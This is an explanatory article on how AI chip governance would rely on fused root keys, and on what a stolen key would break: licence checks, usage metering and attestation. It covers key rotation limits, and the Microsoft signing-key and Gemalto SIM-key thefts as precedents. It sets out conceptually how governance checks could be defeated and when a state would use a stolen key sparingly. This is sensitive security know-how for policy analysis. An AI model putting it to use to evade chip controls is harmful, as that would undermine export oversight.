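# What follows if the root key behind AI chip governance is compromised

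## What is a fused root key, and how would AI chip governance depend on it?

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic used to train and run artificial intelligence models. A leading model needs many thousands of them, only a few companies can design them, and they have to be physically shipped. Governments have therefore treated the chips as a way to control AI. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the United States has limited exports of its most advanced AI chips to China for years, and Chinese companies have repeatedly found ways around the limits.

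Hardware-enabled governance is a family of proposals for putting part of the enforcement inside the chip. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it, would report where the chip is, prove what it is running, or stop it when a permission lapses. This works only if the chip can distinguish genuine firmware from a version that the chip's owner has altered. It does so with a root key, the key pair at the top of the chip's chain of trust. The vendor (the company that designs and sells the chip) keeps the secret half and signs firmware with it, and the chip checks the signatures with the public half. In many chips the public half is fused, meaning that the manufacturer writes it permanently into the silicon.

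A compromise of the root key is any event that lets an unauthorised party sign with it. Nobody has publicly reported one for an AI chip. The damage would be greatest under a regime in which chips stop working without a valid licence, which is still a proposal. Some of the technology for it exists in chips on sale today, and parts of the law are before the US Congress.

### How a signature works

A digital signature lets anyone check that a file came from the holder of a particular secret. In RSA, one of the older schemes, the public half of the key is a pair of numbers, n and e, and the secret half is a number d. The signer first runs the file through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short digest h, and then computes the signature s as the remainder when h^d is divided by n. The checker raises s to the power e, divides by n, and sees whether the remainder is h. With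 toy values n = 55, e = 3 and d = 27, a file whose digest is 2 gets the signature 18. The checker computes 18³ = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55, and accepts the signature. Real values of n are hundreds of digits long, and no one knows a practical way to recover d from n and e at that size. Many chips instead use elliptic-curve schemes, which also have a secret half for signing and a public half for checking. In either case, a valid signature proves that the signer had the secret half, but not who the signer was or how they got it.

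### One governed chip, from power-on to licence check

When a data centre switches on a chip of the proposed kind, the steps up to the licence check are established practice in computer security, though the details vary by product.

A fuse is a microscopic element on a chip that a burst of current permanently alters, so each fuse stores a bit that can change only once. In the factory, vendors commonly fuse a hash of the public key into the chip and leave the key itself in ordinary memory. A 256-bit hash needs 256 fuses, while a 3,072-bit RSA key would need twelve times as many, and finding a different key with the same hash is infeasible in practice.

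When the chip powers on, it runs a small program built into the silicon that no update can change. This program reads the public key from memory, hashes it, and compares the result with the fused value. If they match, it uses the key to check the signature on the first piece of firmware. If either check fails, the chip stops booting.

The first firmware then checks the signature of the next piece, which checks the one after it, until the whole stack is running. This start-up process, in which each piece of firmware runs only if its signature is valid, is called secure boot. Designers usually add a counter, also fused, that rises with each important update. Without it, an owner could reinstall an old version with a known security flaw, because that version's signature is still valid.

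Secure boot protects the chip from bad firmware but gives a remote regulator no information. Attestation provides that information through a signed statement of the chip's identity and firmware, which a remote verifier can check. During start-up, the chip records a hash of each piece of firmware as it loads. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number and the recorded hashes using a secret that only it has, then returns the result with a vendor certificate confirming its identity. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

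Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, already sells products that do this. Nvidia says that in its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, software on the server collects measurements from the chip at run time, and the chip signs them using certificates that lead back to an Nvidia root. A remote Nvidia service compares the measurements with reference values that the company produces when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

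The firmware checks the operating licence last. This licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a governed chip stops or slows down. The firmware confirms that the licence names this chip, verifies its signature with the licensing authority's public key, and checks that it has not expired. The chip cannot reliably track the date, because its owner controls the power supply and the network, so a designer might have the licence expire after a set number of operating hours or calculations. If the licence is valid, the chip runs at full speed.

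That check is ordinary firmware, and the root key determines which firmware the chip will accept. Anyone who holds the secret half of that key could sign a version without the check.

### Four keys that are easy to confuse

A governed chip would involve at least four keys, held by different parties, though discussions of chip security often refer to "the key" or "the root of trust" as if there were only one.

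| Key | What the secret half signs | Who would hold the secret half | Where the checker finds the public half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | Firmware | The vendor, possibly with others | Fused into the chip, often as a hash |
| Identity root | Certificates for individual chips | The vendor | On the verifier's computers |
| Licence key | Operating licences | A regulator, or several parties jointly | In the chip's firmware, or fused |
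| Chip secret | That chip's own attestation reports | The chip alone, in a good design | In the chip's certificate |

The root key and the identity root are the easiest to confuse, because the vendor holds both and may describe either as its root of trust. A chip uses the root key to check whether to trust its firmware, while an outside verifier uses the identity root to check whether to trust the chip. A careful vendor stores the two private keys separately, so a thief who takes one does not automatically have the other. The public half of the identity root is on the verifier's own servers, and the verifier can replace it in an afternoon, although the chips would then need new certificates to match. The public half of the root key is fixed by a value fused into each chip, which nobody can replace after the chip has left the factory.

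The public half of the regulator's licence key can be stored in firmware or fused into the silicon. If it is in firmware, the vendor can replace a stolen licence key with an ordinary update, but the regulator's authority over the chip then rests entirely on the vendor's root key. If it is fused into the silicon, a firmware update cannot remove it, but the loss of the key is also permanent. Even then, the regulator still depends on the vendor as long as the code that checks the fused value is itself firmware.

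Several parties can hold a signing key jointly. In a threshold scheme, for example, five parties might each hold a share of the secret, and any three of them, but no fewer, can produce a signature together. The result looks like an ordinary signature, so a chip needs no special equipment to check it. Alternatively, the chip can accept firmware only if a vendor and two governments have each signed it separately, but the designer must build in this requirement before manufacture. Both arrangements make theft harder because a thief must steal from more than one party. They also address the political worry that a vendor or a single government could use the key against everyone else.

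The chip secret is the narrowest of the four. Either the chip generates it internally or the manufacturer injects it on the production line, in which case the factory's records may still hold a copy. Someone who extracts the secret from one chip can impersonate only that chip, unless they also obtain the factory's records.

### What the main proposals would have chips do

Location verification requires the least from the chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a description of the common version by Erich Grunewald, a researcher on chip export controls. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server times the reply. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds has made a round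 trip of at most 3,000 km, which puts the chip at most 1,500 km away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. The method can only rule places out, because a slow reply may mean that the chip is in China or that the network was busy. Delays in the chip or the cables also increase the calculated maximum distance.

Transformer notes that companies already use the technique commercially and that it has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. In 2025 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relayed a Reuters report that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. The technique requires confidence that the reply came from the chip in question, but it needs no power to stop anything. That confidence comes from the chip secret and the identity root, which rely in turn on secure boot to keep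 rogue firmware from misusing the secret. The technique therefore depends on the root key only indirectly, and how much a thief could do with the key depends on how well the hardware shields the chip secret from the firmware.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, went further by proposing a security module that could enforce operating licences on AI chips for data centres. The module would let a chip operate only if it had valid, current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence. If a regulator learned that a chip had been smuggled, it could decline to renew the licence, and the chip would stop working when the licence expired, even if nobody had found it.

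Offline licensing is a version of the same idea for chips that their owners will not or cannot connect to a regulator's server. The owner obtains a licence file by any means and loads it onto the machine by hand, and the chip checks the signature without contacting anyone. In 2024 James Petrie worked out a minimal design that needs no new silicon. Vendors could deliver it as a firmware update to chips that already verify their firmware, resist rollback to old versions, and have protected memory for storing the licence state. That makes it the quickest route to a licensing regime. It also depends most completely on the root key, because the whole mechanism is firmware.

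Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a design that Petrie developed with Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, are the most ambitious of the four. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitor the instructions and data going in and out, and apply rules that its governors could change over time, such as a cap on the size of a training run. Two countries that distrust each other could use it to verify an agreement without showing each other their code. The design has to specify who signs updates to the rules, and in its international form several parties would approve them together. The enclosure makes a physical attack harder, but it would not stop an update with a valid signature.

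### Where matters stood in December 2026

The bill closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day. The combined text was not yet public, and neither chamber had voted on it. The measure was still likely to pass, because it had stayed in the bill while the House and Senate versions were merged, which is when the White House usually lobbies for final changes, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The House had approved its version of the current defence bill in July, 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

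People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the chip measures had changed very little, so earlier drafts are a fair but uncertain guide to the content. The fullest draft is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) offered on 28 June. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that go abroad. If the bill became law around the turn of the year, the deadline would fall around the end of 2027.

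The June text of the Act is looser than the chip-tracking law that press accounts tend to describe. Periodic on-site audits, periodic "attestations" and location checks by timed signal would all count as mechanisms, and the department could accept others. The draft uses "attestations" in the older sense of a company's formal statement that it has accounted for its chips, which involves no cryptography. Of these three mechanisms, only the timed signal would rely on keys inside the chip. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip, its location and its current user, which requires no key.

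The draft does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States. It would, however, require officials to begin annual assessments within two years of enactment, including estimates of what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms "at-scale". Stealing a root key is one way to do that, so the department would have to consider key compromise even though the draft never mentions keys.

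Before Congress acted, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the location and identity of their chips (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement covers "some" overseas providers and that the results will be available for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia had introduced the same service a year earlier as an opt-in tool for keeping data centres healthy.

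Fleet Intelligence falls far short of a licensing regime. Nvidia describes its software agent as read-only, meaning that it gathers data but changes nothing on the host machine, so it cannot switch a chip off. The service estimates a chip's location from the delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares the accuracy of this method to guessing a computer's location from its internet address. The service supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An operator of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, therefore supplies an inventory without cryptographic proof.

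Coverage is also modest, at more than 100,000 chips by Nvidia's count. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a provider that ignores it. Nvidia will also send people to customer sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there, which does not depend on keeping any key secret.

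In a third initiative, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, has said that he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Advanced processors would need a licence to operate, and each would have to verify its licence before connecting. Infobae reported the plan, drawing on an interview in MIT Technology Review. Tom's Hardware noted that in May 2025 Foster already hoped to prevent chips from booting without the proper export licence. His party will control both chambers from January, which should help the bill get a hearing, but there is no text yet.

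The wording of that text will affect how much enforcement depends on the root key. A licence check "before connecting" could run on a cloud provider's network equipment, outside the chip, and would then have little to do with a fused key. A chip that refuses to boot has to make the decision itself, in firmware, so whoever can sign that firmware controls the decision. Of the three American initiatives, only Foster's bill would make enforcement depend entirely on the root key, and only if it requires the chip to refuse to boot.

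## What does a stolen root key allow, and why can a new key not undo it?

Whoever holds the secret half of a root key can sign firmware that every chip built to trust that key will accept as genuine. How much of a governance regime would fail depends on which of its functions rely on firmware and on whether the thief also took other keys.

### What each stolen key would break

A regime might track each chip's identity, its location, how much it has computed, and whether it has a licence. The root key signs none of this information directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes location checks and usage reports that the chip signs with its own private key, and licences that a regulator issues. But firmware handles much of this work.

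Firmware signed with a stolen root key could omit the licence check. The chip would then run at full speed without a licence, however well the regulator had guarded its own key. Usage metering could fail in the same way. In a simple design, the firmware reads a counter of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work) and reports the total, so altered firmware could report any total.

Location checks and chip identity might hold up better, because they depend on a secret inside the chip that the root key does not reveal. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the security system of one such chip, Nvidia's H100, from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic between the chip and its server. It reports that the chip combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs attestation reports. Different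 firmware therefore produces a different key, even when both versions have valid signatures. Each report also contains 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings, which a verifier compares with Nvidia's reference values. Firmware signed with the stolen key would boot, but a verifier could see that it was not an approved version.

This protection works only if signed firmware cannot tamper with the first measurement or misuse the fused secret. Otherwise the thief could make an altered chip pass for an approved one. According to Gu and colleagues, only one of the H100's security processors can read the fused identity key. That processor's inner workings are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the protection would still work if the root key were stolen. Location checks depend on the same condition, because another machine with the secret could answer for the chip.

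A thief with only the identity root could issue certificates for fake chips, but could not change how a real chip behaves. With such a certificate, software running in a permitted country could impersonate a chip located elsewhere and pass its location checks. Licence checks would still work, because each chip verifies licences with the licence key.

Verifiers could also recover from this loss by using a register of known chips. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, allows a verifier to check a chip's public key against "a trustworthy device registry" rather than a manufacturer's certificate. A fake chip would fail this check because its key would not be in the register. The register would have to date from before the theft or come from records the thief could not alter.

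In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) considers what happens if the private key that the regulator uses to sign licences leaks. In his design, a licence is a small file that names one chip, grants it a number of clock cycles, and carries a number that prevents the owner from using the licence twice. His example grants 10^15 cycles, about a week of work at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Anyone with the private key could forge licences for any chip whose identifier they knew, and owners can read the identifiers of their own chips. Petrie suggests requiring each licence to be signed by several regulators, or by a fraction of an approved group, such as two thirds.

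Petrie says the vendor must also protect its firmware key, because anyone who has it can make modified firmware appear legitimate. An attacker might not need to steal the key because, as Petrie points out, an employee of the manufacturer could introduce a back door or produce a modified version.

A stolen licence key is easier to replace than a stolen root key, because Petrie's design keeps the regulator's public key in firmware, which the vendor can update. But the owner still has to install the update. Petrie warns that a chip last updated before a fix can keep using the flawed version indefinitely, and the same would apply to a chip that still has the old public key. An owner with a supply of forged licences would have good reason not to update, although the regulator could still use attestation to see which chips were out of date.

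A stolen chip secret normally compromises one chip, or a whole batch if the secret was taken from factory records. Researchers showed in 2025 that this kind of theft is possible by extracting attestation keys from commercial server processors. O'Gara and colleagues note that if a regime limited how many chips could work together, even a few compromised chips might connect clusters that were supposed to be separate.

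| Stolen key | What the regime loses | What still works | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | Licence checks and usage metering, plus location and identity if firmware can misuse the chip secret | Checks against approved firmware, if the chip protects its secret | The whole affected generation |
| Identity root | Proof that location and usage reports come from real chips | Secure boot, licences, and identity checks against a register | All chips with certificates under that root, until verifiers stop relying on it |
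| Licence key | Control over who may run a chip | Secure boot, attestation and location checks | Every chip that still accepts the old licence key |
| Chip secret | Trust in that chip's identity, location and usage reports | Its secure boot and licence check | One chip, or a batch if factory records leak |

### Why the old key cannot introduce a new one

Suppose the vendor discovers that someone has stolen the root key, and sends every chip an instruction to trust a new key instead. Each chip can check whether the instruction is genuine only by its signature, which was made with the old key. The thief can use the old key to sign an instruction that names a different key, and that signature will be equally valid. Adding a date, a serial number or a password to the message would not help if the thief could add it too.

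The thief can take over any chip that accepts such instructions, and the vendor cannot repair any chip that does not. The designer could have chips obey the first instruction they receive, but the thief could then send one before the vendor knew about the theft. An owner who wanted to escape the rules could just keep the vendor's message from reaching the chip.

When the key's hash is stored in fuses, the chip also has nowhere to put a replacement, because a fuse can change in only one direction, for example from 0 to 1. About 128 of the bits in a 256-bit hash are ones, and the hash of any replacement key would need ones in all the same places. A random key has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of this, so the vendor could never find one by searching.

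The internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, has a similar problem. A security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the system's answers, and computers called resolvers check those signatures using keys they already trust. *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007) sets out a standard way to replace those keys without visiting every resolver.

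In one example in the standard, a resolver trusts two keys, A and B, and a thief steals B. Without a waiting period, the thief could use B to introduce a new key, C, then revoke B, and the resolver would still trust C. The standard therefore requires resolvers to wait at least 30 days before trusting a new key, while a revocation takes effect immediately. If the rightful owner revokes B during the wait, the resolver discards C, because only B had signed it. The owner can then use A to sign a replacement. The thief cannot revoke A, because revoking a key requires its secret half.

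This recovery works because the thief does not have A. StJohns says the scheme can recover as long as at least one trusted key is safe. If the thief has every trusted key, someone has to update every resolver by hand or through another separate channel. A chip with only one root key is in that position as soon as the key is stolen.

Even a safe spare key does not guarantee recovery. StJohns acknowledges that a determined attacker could keep a particular resolver from receiving the revocation by intercepting the genuine messages sent to it. The standard also lets the resolver's owner decide whether to accept new keys. That is reasonable for the domain name system, where owners generally want correct answers, but a chip smuggler would want the update to fail.

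### When recovery is possible

The argument is strongest when the owner wants to escape the rules and the chip has only one key. Petrie notes that large companies own most AI chips, and many of them would want to keep a thief's firmware off their machines. A cooperative owner could get firmware directly from the vendor, compare its hash with a value published through a separate channel, and block other ways of installing updates. The chip would still accept the thief's firmware, but the owner would keep it from reaching the chip.

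Regulators could encourage this cooperation. Petrie suggests making firmware updates a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future chip purchases. Regulators would also need the vendor, because firmware updates would probably require substantial help from chip designers, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). After a theft, the vendor would have to keep signing genuine updates with the stolen key, because the chips would not accept any other.

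Some boards may have a further safeguard. According to Gu and colleagues, an H100 board can include a separate Microchip controller that checks the first firmware, as the H100's own fixed start-up code also does. An Nvidia product brief that Petrie quotes lists key revocation among the controller's functions. If the controller could switch to a new key, the vendor could sign each release with both keys, the new one for the controller and the old one for the H100. The controller would then block the thief's firmware on a cooperative owner's board. A hostile owner might try to bypass the controller, and the brief does not establish that the H100's own start-up code can revoke a key.

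An inspector who knew where the firmware came from could also watch it being loaded, so no one would need the signature to prove its origin. But a chip with a single fused key would still accept the thief's firmware the next time it started. To make the repair last, the inspector would need to seal the machine or, if the chip had a spare key, permanently switch the chip to that key.

*Trust Anchor Management Protocol (TAMP)* (Housley, Ashmore and Wallace, 2010) describes a way to give a device a spare, or contingency, key alongside its everyday key. The device stores the public half of the contingency key in encrypted form. The authority uses the secret half only once, to sign a message that replaces both keys and contains what the device needs to decrypt the public half. However, the everyday key can authorise the same replacement, so a thief who had it could remove the contingency key before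 its owner used it. A safer design would let only the contingency key authorise a replacement.

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, provides spare keys in a different way. CHIPS Alliance's *rom spec* says that the fixed start-up code hashes four elliptic-curve keys together, along with 32 keys of another type if the manufacturer has enabled them, and checks the result against a single fused value. CHIPS Alliance's separate list of the chip's fuses includes four bits for revoking individual elliptic-curve keys. If one of these keys leaked, the vendor could revoke it and sign with another, but could not add a fifth because that would change the hash.

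The spare keys would help only if the vendor stored them separately, since a thief who got into a shared vault could take all four. Someone would also have to revoke the stolen key on each chip, and a hostile owner could prevent that.

If every firmware release required two signatures, one stolen key would not be enough to authorise firmware, and no repair would be needed. A specification from CHIPS Alliance describes "dual signature verification", in which the manufacturer and the device owner both authorise firmware. This would protect an honest owner from a thief, but a dishonest owner could willingly sign firmware that evades the regulator's rules. For governance, the second signer would have to be someone who wanted the rules to stay in place, such as the regulator.

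*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes moving the authorisation check into thousands of security blocks throughout the chip, and says the system could require several independent entities to approve the chip's use. If the blocks worked independently of the firmware, a thief could not remove the check by signing a new version. The keys that the blocks trusted would then become the critical ones, and the paper says outsiders' trust would depend on a detailed investigation of how the manufacturer installs them. The design could not protect chips that customers already have, and the paper warns that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture and even longer to displace old chips.

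### What verifiers can still do

Verifiers can change their own rules without changing the chips. They could reject the whole affected generation, accept only approved firmware, or enrol the chips again in person. Each option would burden honest owners.

The simplest response would be to reject the whole generation of chips. Gu and colleagues found that an H100's identity depends on a chain of five certificates, including one for the chip model, and that the verifier checks with an online Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked. Revoking the model certificate would presumably make every chip of that model fail the check. The chips would still run, but honest owners could no longer use them to prove where the chips are or to sell services that require attestation. If an export permit depended on that proof of location, these owners might be in breach of it. Smugglers would lose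 very little if their chips were not reporting to anyone.

A verifier could instead continue to trust the generation but accept only firmware on a published list. This works only if the chip measures its firmware accurately, as described above, and the list is authentic. In Nvidia's system, each file of reference values has its own certificate chain, and the verifier keeps a local copy of the root. If the thief might also have stolen the key that signs the list, the verifier could use a copy of the list saved before the theft. Owners would have to interrupt work to install approved versions, and could not use an urgent fix until it was on the list. An operator that kept an unlisted older version because its software needed that version would fail the check.

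In-person enrolment would help most after the loss of the identity root or the factory's records. An inspector would confirm that each chip was genuine and record its public key in a new register. If the thief might have a chip's secret, that chip would need a new secret. Caliptra has a 256-bit fuse field for extra randomness, separate from the factory secret, which could let an owner give the chip an identity that the factory's records do not reveal.

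Assuming five minutes per chip, enrolling 100,000 chips would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four people working full time for a year. Owners would also have to admit the inspectors and might have to take machines out of service. Enrolment would not repair the loss of the root key, because a chip with a new identity would still accept the thief's firmware.

### The danger to owners who follow the rules

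Honest owners would also have to worry about attacks on their own chips. Gu and colleagues describe secure boot as protection against malicious firmware, including from an attacker who controls the server and tries to update the chip's firmware. A stolen root key would remove that protection. An attacker would still need a way into each data centre, but could then install firmware that copied a company's AI models, corrupted its calculations or stopped its chips from working. Reinstalling the server's operating system might not remove the malicious firmware.

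The owner's customers could be at risk too. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system for running sensitive work, such as healthcare analysis, on cloud computers without letting the cloud provider see the data. The design treats the hardware manufacturer as trusted, and its attestation reports trace back to the manufacturer's root. If a thief could forge those reports, a customer might send confidential data to a machine that only appeared secure.

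Mass disabling of chips would be a particular danger under a licensing regime. Unlike a smuggler, who needs the chips to keep working, a hostile state might want to shut down a rival's data centres. The thief could sign firmware that rejected every licence, or that damaged fuses so that no later update could restore the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends caution with verification systems that can also enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A thief could bypass a requirement that existed only in the regulator's procedures, so the chip itself would have to check for the approvals, in a way that new firmware could not remove.

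This danger would also make owners' behaviour harder to interpret. After a theft, a careful company might block all remote firmware updates until it was sure which were genuine, while a smuggler would block them to avoid the repair. The regulator would see the same lack of response from both, so cutting off every chip that had not updated would punish some of the most careful owners.

### Which chips would be affected

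When the manufacturer fixed the key in a chip matters more than when the chip was sold. The affected generation would include chips in data centres, in transit, in warehouses, and at the factory if they already had the old key. The number of factory chips the manufacturer could save would depend on where the key was stored.

OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes a chip whose fixed start-up code reads the public keys from one-time-programmable memory, such as fuses. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains that writing the keys during manufacturing lets the company assign different keys to different product versions and rotate them. After a theft, the company could put a new key in every chip that had not yet received a key. Finished chips with the old key would remain affected unless they also had a safe spare key.

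If the key were part of the chip's fixed circuitry, the manufacturer would have to change the photomasks, the templates used to print the circuit on the silicon. Chips in production could also be affected if they had already reached the layer containing the key.

Putting the key in fixed circuitry instead of fuses could leave many more chips with the old key. As an illustration, suppose a factory finishes 50,000 chips a week, keeps two weeks of finished stock, and takes 14 weeks to make each chip. If the factory programmed the fuses at the end of production, 100,000 finished chips would have the old key, and the next chip could have a new one. With the key in fixed circuitry, up to 700,000 unfinished chips could also be affected, and the factory would need new masks before it could start making replacements.

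Spare keys could save some of this stock. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes an earlier design that could hold up to eight keys, each of which the manufacturer could permanently invalidate during manufacturing. If one production key leaked and another remained safe, the manufacturer could invalidate the stolen key before shipping the chips. Without a safe spare, it could scrap the stock or sell it to buyers who did not need on-chip controls. The June draft of the Chip Security Act, for example, does not cover chips inside the United States.

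Before putting a new key into any chip, the vendor would also need to find out how the thief got the old one. If an employee had copied it, or an intruder still had access to the signing system, the new key might be stolen too.

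## How does a silent theft differ from a public leak?

Chips accept forged firmware after either a silent theft or a public leak of the key. After a silent theft, only the thief can exploit this, and the vendor cannot start any of these repairs because neither it nor the regulator knows that someone else has the key. A public leak alerts them both, but it also makes the secret half of the key available to everyone, as happened when someone published the master key for HDCP, a copy-protection scheme for video.

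| | Silent theft | Public leak |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sign firmware | The thief, and anyone the thief chooses | Anyone who finds a copy of the key |
| For how long | As long as affected chips run, and in secret until someone notices | As long as affected chips run |
| How visibly | Only as visibly as the thief uses the key | Everyone can see that the key is out |
| What the regime believes | That its chips still obey the rules | That any affected chip might not |

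A public leak helps people who could never have stolen the key themselves. They would still need firmware that runs the chip properly without the licence check. This firmware is hard to write, but only one capable group has to write it. If that group posted a signed file online, a smuggler with fifty chips could install it by following instructions.

The response to a public leak can start the same day, beginning with chips in the factory that do not yet have the old key.

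After a silent theft, the factory keeps making affected chips because nobody knows the key has been stolen. If it finishes 50,000 chips a week, as in the earlier illustration, it would add 300,000 chips to the affected generation in six weeks and 5.2 million in two years. The regulator would also keep basing decisions on reports that the thief might be falsifying. It might approve a large export because the chips in the previous one appeared to have stayed where they should, or cut its inspection budget because the chips' reports seemed sufficient.

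A silent theft can become a public leak at any time. The thief might sell a copy of the key to someone careless, lose the key to another intruder, or publish it to embarrass the governments behind the regime.

### Why a state might use the key sparingly

Each use of a stolen key could reveal the theft, so a thief has to decide which uses are worth the risk. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) model this choice for secret methods of attacking computers, such as exploiting an unknown software flaw. They describe each method by two probabilities. Stealth (S) is the chance that the method will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work then if the attacker waits.

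The attacker knows how much is at stake this year but not in future years. The best policy is to pick a threshold, T, and use the method only when the stakes, s, are at least that high. The value of the method is then:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

Here G(T) is the average gain when the attacker uses the method, and w discounts future gains, so if w is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. In one of the paper's examples, a die roll sets the stakes each year from 1 to 6, and P is 0.8. The attacker does best by waiting for a 3 or higher if stealth is 0.1, but by using the method every year if stealth is 0.7.

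The model does not cover signing keys, but it is easy to extend to them. A fused key has very high persistence because the vendor cannot change it in chips it has already sold. Axelrod and Iliev use stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 to reflect that the most important events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones. With those stakes and persistence (P) set to 1, the formula gives a threshold for using the key of 4 if each use has a 5% chance of exposing the thief, 16 if the chance is 50%, and 32 if it is 90%. A state that expected detection would save the key for something like a war, while one that could use it quietly would do so in most years.

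In the model, a method stops working once the victim finds and fixes the weakness. This is only partly true of a fused root key, which would still work on the thief's own chips after everyone knew about the theft.

How sparingly a state uses a stolen key depends on its goal. If it wants to run smuggled chips in its own data centres, it can use the key every day without outsiders seeing, and it would keep much of the benefit even after the theft was discovered. It has far more reason to wait if it wants to shut down a rival's data centres or cheat on a treaty, because those plans depend on surprise or the other side's trust.

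### The Microsoft key

Hackers stole a signing key from Microsoft and used it selectively. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US panel of government officials and private-sector experts. The key signed tokens, small files that prove to a mail server that a user has logged in. In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that the panel links to the Chinese government, began using the key to make its own tokens.

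Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let the forged tokens open business and government mailboxes too. The group could therefore read essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, but it chose accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets, weighing what it could learn against the risk of detection, and the small number of victims is consistent with this.

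The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence, which few if any other victims had bought. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged on 16 June could have been normal. The staff rated the activity a moderate event, investigated it anyway, and contacted Microsoft the same day.

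Microsoft first assumed that the group had used stolen passwords or infected devices. It took Microsoft ten days to realise that the tokens had valid signatures but had not come from its own systems. The group had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks by the time Microsoft shut it out. The intrusion may have started earlier than the logs show, because Microsoft normally kept them for only 30 days.

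Microsoft never established how the group got the key, or when. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it and a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. Nine months later they were still investigating. Microsoft thinks a 2021 break-in to its corporate network by the same group was probably connected, but has no direct evidence. If Microsoft is right, the group could have had the key for about two years before anyone noticed. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that industry investigators link the group to the 2011 theft of secrets behind RSA's SecurID login tokens, so this was probably not its first such theft.

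Microsoft could at least revoke the key. None of its own systems still signed with it, so any new signature had to come from the thief, and investigators used those signatures to work out what the group had accessed. A chip vendor with a single fused key could not tell the thief's signatures from its own this way, because it would have to keep signing its firmware with the stolen key.

### The SIM card keys

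The State Department could detect the Microsoft theft because the thief had to log in to someone else's server. A thief who can use a key on their own equipment may leave nothing to detect. The Intercept (2015) published secret documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden that describe how Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and its American counterpart, the NSA, collected keys for SIM cards in 2010 and 2011. SIM cards are the small chips that identify phones to their networks.

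One target was Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards, which produced about 2 billion a year. Gemalto put a secret key on each card and sent the phone company a copy. According to the documents, GCHQ searched the emails of people in the industry to find these copies in transit. In one two-week trial, it obtained 85,000 keys from six email addresses. In a slide, GCHQ also claimed that it had planted malware on Gemalto's computers and said it believed it had the company's "entire network".

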